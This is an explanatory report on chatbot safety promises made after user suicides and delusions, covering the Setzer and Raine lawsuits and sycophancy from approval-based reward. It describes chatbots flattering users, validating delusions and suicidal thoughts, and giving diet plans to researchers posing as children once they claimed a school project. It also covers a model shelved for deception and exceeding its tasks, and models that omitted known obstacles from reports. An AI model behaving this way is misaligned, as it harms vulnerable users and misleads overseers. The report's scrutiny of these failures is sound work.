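# Holding AI companies to their chatbot safety promises after mental-health incidents

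## What happened to users, and why did chatbot companies begin to make safety promises?

A chatbot safety promise is a company's public statement that its chatbot will have, do or avoid something to protect users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has promised to recognise users in distress and steer them towards human help. Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, has promised to protect minors, and Meta, Google and Anthropic have made their own commitments. Most of these promises followed deaths and mental-health crises among users, and two lawsuits did more than any others to prompt them. In both, parents alleged that a chatbot had contributed to the suicide of a teenage son.

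### How user approval shapes a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers then turn this model into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, while others measure whether users like it.

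The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer are one measure of whether users like it. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model rewarded for approval will drift towards agreement. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests.

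The size of the drift depends on how much weight each signal gets. OpenAI's post doesn't give the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user announces a plan to give up sleep in order to finish a great discovery. A frank reply scores 0.8 on accuracy and safety and 0.3 on user approval, while an admiring reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.75 to 0.63. If approval counts for 40%, the admiring reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.60.

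In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Thumbs ratings have this weakness because users give them on reading the answer, when agreement feels good, and the ratings don't record what the advice led to a month later.

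Long conversations add a second problem. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hours of despairing or grandiose talk become part of the input for its next answer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. Users who have the longest conversations are the most exposed to this problem, and a lonely or sleepless person may keep talking for most of a night.

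Memory, a feature that carries details from earlier chats into later ones, can both create and reduce risks for users. OpenAI reported that it had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Without memory, however, if a person writes about suicide on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday, the chatbot has no record of the risk. Signs of danger can be subtle and spread across many messages, as OpenAI wrote in 2026, so a safeguard that reads one message at a time will miss some of them.

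### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversation with companion chatbots on Character.AI. People use companion chatbots for an ongoing personal relationship, often with a character. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, filed suit in a federal court in Florida against the developer, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which held a licence to the technology. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that hers was the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide.

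Garcia alleges that Character.AI's chatbots drew her son into sexual role-play and that the platform had no way to alert an adult when he wrote about suicide. Her complaint, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), accuses the company of programming its chatbots to pass as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover". Her lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, adds that he lost sleep, struggled at school and withdrew from other people.

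Character.AI responded on 23 October 2024 by posting condolences on X with a link to a list of new measures, some of them for users under 18, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2024). Decrypt's *Character AI Imposes New Safety Rules After Teen User Commits Suicide* (2024) reports that the company promised "improved detection, response and intervention" for messages that broke its rules, and a notice telling users how long they had spent on the platform. Another feature would react to keywords related to suicide, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

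Character.AI declined to comment on the litigation. In court, it and Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Judge Anne Conway let the case go forward in May 2025. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury weighed Garcia's account against the company's. Garcia also told the senators that she had not been allowed to read her son's final messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

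Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, used ChatGPT, which is a general assistant rather than a companion app. He turned to it for help with schoolwork in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's summary of the complaint, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025.

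The Raines allege that over thousands of exchanges ChatGPT became their son's "closest confidant" (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2025), validated his darkest thoughts and helped him plan his death. The family expects to show that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o to market over the objections of its own safety team, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

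OpenAI published its post about long conversations on the day of the filing. Besides the admission, the post listed plans to better recognize distress other than suicidal intent, offer one-click access to emergency services, provide a way to reach a trusted contact, and add parental controls. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI set out its plans for the next 120 days and said that parental controls would arrive within a month.

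In its legal answer in November, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. But a long chat history could contain both a hundred referrals and a harmful answer, which is the kind of failure OpenAI had described in August.

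The dates suggest that the lawsuits led to the promises, and OpenAI came close to saying so in its August post, which explained that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to share its plans earlier than intended. But three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI had already declared in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal was not to hold users' attention. The suits seem to have determined when the promises came and made them more precise. The companies soon faced government pressure too. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was examining seven companies over their chatbots' effects on children. State attorneys general began to sue OpenAI in 2026.

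### The kinds of harm that families and users allege

The lawsuits mainly concern suicide and self-harm. In November 2025, lawyers asked for a single judge to hear eight California suits against OpenAI (petition included with Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Five of the eight concern deaths. Those who died were aged 16 to 48, and only two were minors. The court joined twelve cases in February 2026. More suits have followed, including one in October 2026 over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

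The other three plaintiffs in the petition, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, are alive and say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. A later suit, reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, concerns a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened delusions he already had. Journalists often call such episodes "AI psychosis". In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue against treating this as a new illness. They point out that the label covers both people whose existing condition grew worse and people who may have fallen ill through the chatbot, and that it covers beliefs ranging from contact with angels to love for a machine. They cite a survey of press cases that sorted the delusions into spiritual or messianic beliefs, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment. Psychiatrists knew of delusions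 like these long before chatbots. Nielsen and Osler also found no systematic empirical research, only anecdotes, case reports and commentary, so nobody can yet say how common these episodes are. The petition can't be used to count cases either, because it attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, including Adam Raine, as a lawyers' category rather than a diagnosis.

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that displaces a user's relationships, duties or wellbeing. Plaintiffs seldom present it as the whole injury. In the California petition, the lawyers allege that it led to the other injuries. They say that stored memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and round-the-clock availability created a dependence that crowded out other people. Of these harms, emotional reliance is the most closely tied to what makes a chatbot pleasant to use,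 and it may be the hardest for companies to promise to prevent.

The evidence on disordered eating comes more from tests than from lawsuits. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-injury. Fortune reported that the chatbot usually gave a warning first, but produced detailed plans, including severely restricted diets, once the researchers claimed the request was for a school project. The test shows that a determined child could obtain such plans, but it did not measure how many children have.

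Violence towards others is the rarest allegation. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had repeatedly affirmed his belief that she was poisoning him, according to press accounts that Nielsen and Osler cite. Each death led to a lawsuit, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the one over Soelberg's death, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. Two Texas families have sued Character.AI, alleging among other things that a chatbot described killing one's parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

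The Soelberg case involved delusion, violence and suicide. These kinds of harm often overlap, but they call for different safeguards. A filter for suicidal language will miss someone who feels wonderful and has not slept for two nights. In August 2025, OpenAI gave such a user as an example of a danger that ChatGPT might fail to recognise.

### How many people use chatbots

Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI's products reach more than one billion people a week. The figure includes the company's programming and workplace tools, but CTV News noted that ChatGPT accounts for most of it. Character.AI is far smaller, with over 20 million monthly users in 2025, most of them young, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. Among a billion users, a failure that affects one in a thousand affects a million people.

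Minors are a large part of the audience for chatbots. In an autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily, Courthouse News reported. Most wanted information or help with schoolwork. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), the full account of that survey, found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. About one in ten adults have also used them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

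Younger children use chatbots too. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) cites a survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot and 40% named ChatGPT. Estimates for companion chatbots are less reliable. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of teenagers had tried one, a larger share than had used any chatbot in the Pew survey. The two surveys probably defined "companion" and "chatbot" differently, and the 72% is best read as an upper bound.

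### Turning points, 2024 to 2026

- February 2024: Sewell Setzer dies.
- October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI and Google; Character.AI announces new safety measures.
- April 2025: OpenAI releases and withdraws a sycophantic GPT-4o update; Adam Raine dies.
- 21 May 2025: A federal judge lets Garcia's suit go forward.
- 26 August 2025: The Raines sue OpenAI, which publishes its safety plans the same day.
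- September 2025: OpenAI introduces parental controls.
- 27 October 2025: The company reports fewer poor replies to distressed users in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).
- 29 October 2025: Character.AI says it will bar under-18s from open-ended chat.
- 6 November 2025: Seven more users and families sue OpenAI in California.
- January 2026: Garcia's case settles; OpenAI says it will use age prediction to give minors a teenage version of ChatGPT.
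- 3 February 2026: A California judge joins twelve ChatGPT cases in one proceeding.
- 7 May 2026: Adults can name someone for ChatGPT to notify in a crisis, under OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).
- June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens.
- 14 October 2026: Eight more states sue OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report.

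## What have the companies promised, and which promises can be checked?

Chatbot companies usually make their safety promises in posts on their own websites, where they choose the wording and can change it later. OpenAI has published many such posts. One of its most far-reaching promises came three weeks after the Raines sued, when *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, by chief executive Sam Altman (2025), put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Altman pledged that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. OpenAI launched its first tools for families thirteen days later (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025) and a separate version of the chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds the following August (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

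Anthropic allows only adults to use its chatbot, Claude. In *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025), it described a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and triggers a banner pointing the user to a helpline. Google announced similar changes to its chatbot, Gemini, in April 2026. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a one-touch link to a crisis hotline that stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google made the changes as lawsuits accused it and its rivals of designing chatbots that led users to self-harm, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*.

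Some commitments are much less specific. In July 2023, Microsoft, Meta and five other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later examined. Those commitments mention "protecting children" but include nothing definite about a user in crisis. Meta has since made more specific promises about minors and chatbot characters. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not sign the White House commitments, but it joined a general pledge on risk management and transparency at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, found that xAI's website mentioned safety but left out other key parts of responsible AI. Character.AI signed neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul pledge.

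| Date | Company | Promise and any deadline | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and two others, in Wang and colleagues | "protecting children"; no deadline | A White House initiative |
| May 2024 | xAI and 15 others, in Wang and colleagues | Better risk management, accountability and transparency | The Seoul AI summit |
| 23 October 2024 | Character.AI | "improved detection, response and intervention" | Garcia's lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death |
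| March 2025 | Character.AI, in Axios | Parental controls, introduced that month | Garcia's lawsuit |
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI | "we commit to blocking launches" over model behaviour; no deadline | The sycophantic GPT-4o update |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI | Break reminders from that day; better detection of distress, no deadline | GPT-4o's failures to recognise delusion or dependency |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls "soon"; one-click access to emergency services, no deadline | The Raines' lawsuit |
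| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI | "as many of these improvements as possible" in 2025; parental controls within a month | The Raines' lawsuit |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI, in Altman | "we will attempt to contact the users' parents"; no deadline | The Raines' lawsuit |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Age prediction, "over the coming months" | The Raines' lawsuit |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI | Standard tests for emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies in future releases | The Raines' lawsuit |
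| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI | To bar under-18s from open-ended chat | Lawsuits by families |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | "committed to publishing our methods and results transparently"; no deadline | No incident named |
| 7 April 2026 | Google, in Jones Bell and Richardson | One-touch hotline access; no reinforcing of false beliefs; $30 million for helplines over three years | Lawsuits against Google and its rivals |
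| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI | To "strive" to review Trusted Contact alerts within an hour | Lawsuits over deaths and delusions |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | To "measure and publish what we are learning"; no deadline | Lawsuits by families and by Florida |

### Five kinds of promise

A promise can be checked only if some observation would show that the company had broken it. The evidence needed depends on whether the company promised to provide a feature, make it perform to a standard, have staff follow a process, refrain from doing something, or publish information.

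Anyone with the right kind of account can check whether a feature exists. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it launched them 27 days later. A more detailed promise gives outsiders more to check. OpenAI had said that parents would be able to disable features "including memory and chat history", but at launch it listed memory, and not chat history, among the things a parent could turn off.

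Promises about how well a chatbot performs are harder to check. Jones Bell and Richardson say Google has trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs. To find out how well that worked, a tester would need a fixed set of conversations, a definition of an acceptable reply and a pass mark, and their post gives none of these. Anthropic did publish scores for its longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. But Anthropic promised no minimum score, so even 56% would not have broken a promise.

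Most of the evidence for whether a company follows a promised process is internal. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to block a launch over worrying model behaviour even when user tests looked good. To check this, an auditor would want to see what testers reported before each release, who approved it and which releases the company delayed. Outsiders mainly see the models it released. OpenAI's October 2025 promise to test future models for emotional reliance is easier to check from outside, because the company describes its safety testing of big launches in public documents called system cards. Readers can look for the test in each card, though the card may not show whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

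One authenticated transcript can show that a company has broken a promise not to do something. For example, Altman wrote that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing. Testing alone cannot show that this never happens. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 conversations without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly one in a thousand. Even this holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, including the very long ones in which safeguards weaken.

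A promise to publish is easy to check if the company says what it will publish and when. Anthropic specified neither, though it did publish some unflattering results, including a test in which Opus 4.5 appropriately changed course in only 10% of older, possibly sycophantic conversations. It also releases figures every six months. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. That page links to the company's protocol for suicide and self-harm but doesn't report how many users saw the crisis banner, a figure Anthropic had never promised to publish.

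OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, said the company would share more "in the coming weeks" about tests that simulate long conversations with distressed users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gave details of related safety updates eleven weeks later. That may have been late, but "the coming weeks" is not a specific deadline.

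### How the wording limits a promise

OpenAI's September 2025 plan covered a 120-day period that ended on 31 December. Parental controls had a deadline, but for the other improvements the company promised "a focused effort" to launch "as many of these improvements as possible" that year. Only OpenAI could judge how many were possible. Trusted Contact launched 127 days after the period ended, which did not contradict the promise as worded.

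OpenAI had committed to even less on that feature. In its August post, OpenAI said it was "considering" letting ChatGPT contact a chosen person in severe cases and "exploring" a network of therapists whom users could reach through the chatbot. These statements describe only what the company was thinking about, though a reader in distress might take them as product announcements. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) has the same problem a year later. The company plans to develop guidance for families and intends to make it available across school communities, but gives no date for either.

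OpenAI wrote only that a user's chosen contact "may be notified" under its Trusted Contact feature, which can make failures impossible for the contact to detect. An automated system has to flag a conversation and a human reviewer has to judge it serious before the contact gets a message. If no message comes, the contact can't tell whether the user was safe, the system missed the danger or a reviewer decided against an alert. OpenAI has a fair reason to be cautious, because a firmer promise could encourage people to rely on the feature alone. *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, warns against this because the feature is not an emergency service. The company could still state the conditions under which it will send an alert, and report how often it sends one when those conditions are met.

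OpenAI has added qualifications to its promise to alert parents. Altman's original promise covered under-18 users in general, without limiting it to those whose parents had linked accounts. Thirteen days later, OpenAI said it "will contact parents" of teenagers with linked accounts if reviewers found signs of acute distress, unless the parents had opted out. It was still working out when to involve the emergency services. In 2026, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company "may" send an alert "in limited situations". The launch post for OpenAI's teenage version refers to alerts "in limited high-risk situations". A parent who heard nothing after a frightening conversation could have cited Altman's sentence as a broken promise, but would have almost no basis for that complaint under the 2026 wording.

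### Promises that change after publication

The later wording doesn't prove that OpenAI sends fewer alerts, and the company has widened them in some respects. It extended alerts to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to a note dated 13 July 2026 at the top of *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean edition of its parental-controls announcement. In August it added alerts related to eating disorders.

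A dated note at least lets readers separate the original promise from the addition, but OpenAI's help pages give only the time since the last update. When Trusted Contact launched in May 2026, OpenAI described alerts about conversations in which a user may have discussed self-harm. By August, the help page, which describes the feature more fully, referred to suicide instead. A person who talks about self-injury without wanting to die fits the May description but may not fit the August one. Without a history of changes, users can't tell whether OpenAI narrowed the rule or only reworded it.

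The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior." In October 2025, OpenAI said more explicitly that, with distressed users, its models should respect the users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk.

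By August 2026 OpenAI had also revised its rules for users under 18. According to the post that launched its teenage version, ChatGPT should now avoid romantic language as well as romantic or sexualised role-play, and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Testers can agree fairly easily on whether a reply used romantic language, but much less easily on whether it encouraged dependence. Judging a past conversation also requires the version of the rules that applied on that day.

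### Two attempts to score companies against their words

Aaronson and Moreno compared Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They read the companies' websites, counted words such as "safety", "fair" and "accountable" in technical reports, and asked each chatbot five questions about its own training. They found Google the most committed to responsible AI, but none of the four named a person or board accountable for it on its website. Their keywords made up 391 of the 97,854 words in the three technical reports available (xAI had not published one in time). That is 0.4%, although they give it as .004%.

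The choice of evidence is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A company can use the word "safety" often and still build an unsafe product. The count also includes "responsiveness" as a form of "responsible". The OpenAI report that Aaronson and Moreno analysed described GPT-4, but the chatbot they questioned ran on GPT-4o. A chatbot's account of its training is also weak evidence of what its developers did, because it can produce plausible text on any subject. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge this objection but believe the answers still reflect training priorities. Their paper opens with Adam Raine's death, but none of their questions concerned suicide or distress, so the results can't show whether companies kept their promises in that area.

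Wang and colleagues used a stricter method. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had themselves disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Meta scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

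The scores reflect public evidence, so a company that did the work without disclosing it got a zero. A company could also get a point for a single helpful step, despite contradictory behaviour elsewhere. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. OpenAI also earned this point. Adam Raine had been using ChatGPT for about three months by the cut-off date, but the indicator did not measure how the chatbot answered a suicidal teenager. Wang and colleagues consider "protecting children" too vague to judge well.

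Their paper is also inconsistent about the average score for securing model weights, the files that hold a trained model, giving 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The whole difference comes from the software company Palantir, which gets zero in one version and full marks in the other. This doesn't affect the chatbot companies' scores, but it shows why it helps that the team released its reasons for every score.

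Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show it had been met. They also praise an Anthropic page that lists the company's voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page's entry on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, lists the first version in September 2023 and a revision in February 2026. A similar page for crisis features would make it much easier to see which promises a company had kept, dropped or rewritten.

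### Turning a vague promise into a testable one

When it launched Trusted Contact, OpenAI wrote that "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour". This is one of the more precise statements any company has made, but a review that took longer wouldn't break it, because "strive" promises only an effort. A reader also can't tell when the hour begins, or whether the figure applies to every case or to the average.

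Averages can hide the cases that matter most. If reviewers reach 90 conversations after 10 minutes and another 10 after 310 minutes, the average wait is 40 minutes, even though one user in ten waited more than five hours.

A testable version might read as follows, with invented figures:

> In every calendar quarter from 1 January 2027, trained reviewers will decide whether to alert the contact within 60 minutes of the automated flag for at least 95% of flagged conversations. If they decide to send an alert, ChatGPT will send it within five minutes. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, we will publish the number of flagged conversations, the share decided in time and the longest wait.

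If the system flagged 2,000 conversations in a quarter and reviewers decided on 1,880 of them in time, the share would be 94% and OpenAI would have broken its promise. An auditor could check the published figure against a sample of the company's logs. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT notifies users when it flags a conversation for human review, so users could check some cases themselves by comparing the time of that notice with the time their contact received the alert. They could not check cases in which reviewers decided not to send an alert.

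The company could meet this target more easily by flagging fewer people, so it would also need to make a promise about detection. It could promise, for example, that the system will flag at least 90% of test conversations that independent clinicians judge to show serious danger. It would also have to publish the rate of false alarms, because a system that flagged everyone would meet the detection promise. OpenAI said in October 2025 that catching a useful share of dangerous conversations means tolerating some false alarms.

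## Have the promises to make chatbots less sycophantic been kept?

OpenAI has partly kept its promises about sycophancy. By its own figures, GPT-5 flattered users much less than GPT-4o did, and outside researchers have found that its newer models endorse delusions far less often. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would now hold back a flattering model that users liked. Anthropic, Google and xAI have promised less, and their models vary widely in how sycophantic they are.

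### How the April 2025 update passed its tests

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Each update combines many small training changes, which staff often test one at a time. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing changes separately could easily miss such a combined effect.

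OpenAI then tested the combined model, which generally did well on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a chatbot's habit of reflecting a user's mood or views, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

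OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert staff who chat with each model before launch, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, citing its tone and style, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the model because the test results were good, and later said this was "the wrong call".

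The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

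### What OpenAI promised afterwards

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the longer post that followed, OpenAI said it would:

- change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
- give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses people's feedback;
- add sycophancy tests to its checks before release;
- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch;
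- give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations;
- let users choose from several default personalities.

The promise to block launches matters most because OpenAI had just wrongly decided to launch the April update. The company said it would block a launch based on indirect measurements or its testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

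### The figures published with GPT-5

OpenAI published sycophancy figures in August 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), changing a system prompt has less effect on a model than changing its training, so the company trained GPT-5 directly to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's replies in conversations typical of real use for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal.

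OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that might draw a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, the main model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. OpenAI used the latest GPT-4o for these comparisons, not the version it had withdrawn, so the improvement doesn't depend on an unusually bad baseline.

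The figures are still hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't explain the scale, so readers can't convert a score of 0.052 into a share of replies. The percentage reductions lack a starting rate. A 69% reduction would leave about one sycophantic reply in 32 if the starting rate had been one in ten, but about one in 3,200 if it had been one in a thousand.

GPT-5 may also have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader detects. A model rewarded for low sycophancy scores may drop effusive praise but keep agreeing with users in ways the grader misses. OpenAI doesn't say whether it measured the results with the same grader it used in training. An outside test would help show whether this happened.

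### GPT-4o's return and the later system cards

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI offered it again to paying customers. In OpenAI's own recent test, GPT-4o had scored nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. OpenAI had promised people more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, but only "to the extent that it is safe and feasible". Less than three weeks after the GPT-5 launch, the Raines sued over their son's use of ChatGPT.

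Later system cards make progress on sycophancy harder to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance among teenagers. Its contents list has separate headings for hallucinations, deceptive behaviour and mental-health conversations, but none for sycophancy in the chapters on model safety, health or alignment. The model-safety and health headings in OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), don't include sycophancy either. OpenAI's mental-health tests probably catch some sycophantic replies, but they don't give readers a sycophancy score to compare across models.

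Even a new score might not be comparable with the old one. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so readers should generally not compare results across system cards. To show a trend, the company would have to run the same test on old and new models, as it did for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Has OpenAI blocked a launch?

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list of reasons to block a launch, so the decision counts in the company's favour.

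But OpenAI had other strong reasons to stop this model. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use of such models. A model with these abilities that deceives people and exceeds its instructions could do great damage, and a company might well hold it back even if it had never promised anything about flattery.

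GPT-6.1 Astra also failed its tests, whereas the April 2025 update had passed its own and pleased users. OpenAI's promise will be hardest to keep when a model scores well, users like it, and only the testers' impressions count against it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has stopped a launch in those circumstances.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026 even though they were less honest than GPT-6 Astra in one respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI may have had good reason to release the models, since they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in 2025 the company did not say how bad a behaviour problem must be to block a launch, so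 outsiders can't tell whether this one should have. None of the seven safety highlights that Mowshowitz relays concerns sycophancy.

### What independent tests found

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. The researchers looked for 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or attributing grand significance to a user's ideas. They picked stretches of about 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved in one of these ways, which gave them 589 different conversation histories.

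Each tested model received a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed the behaviour in question. The researchers returned to the original transcript for the user's next message, so a good reply from the tested model never improved the rest of the conversation.

The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour. In the last row, a higher figure is better.

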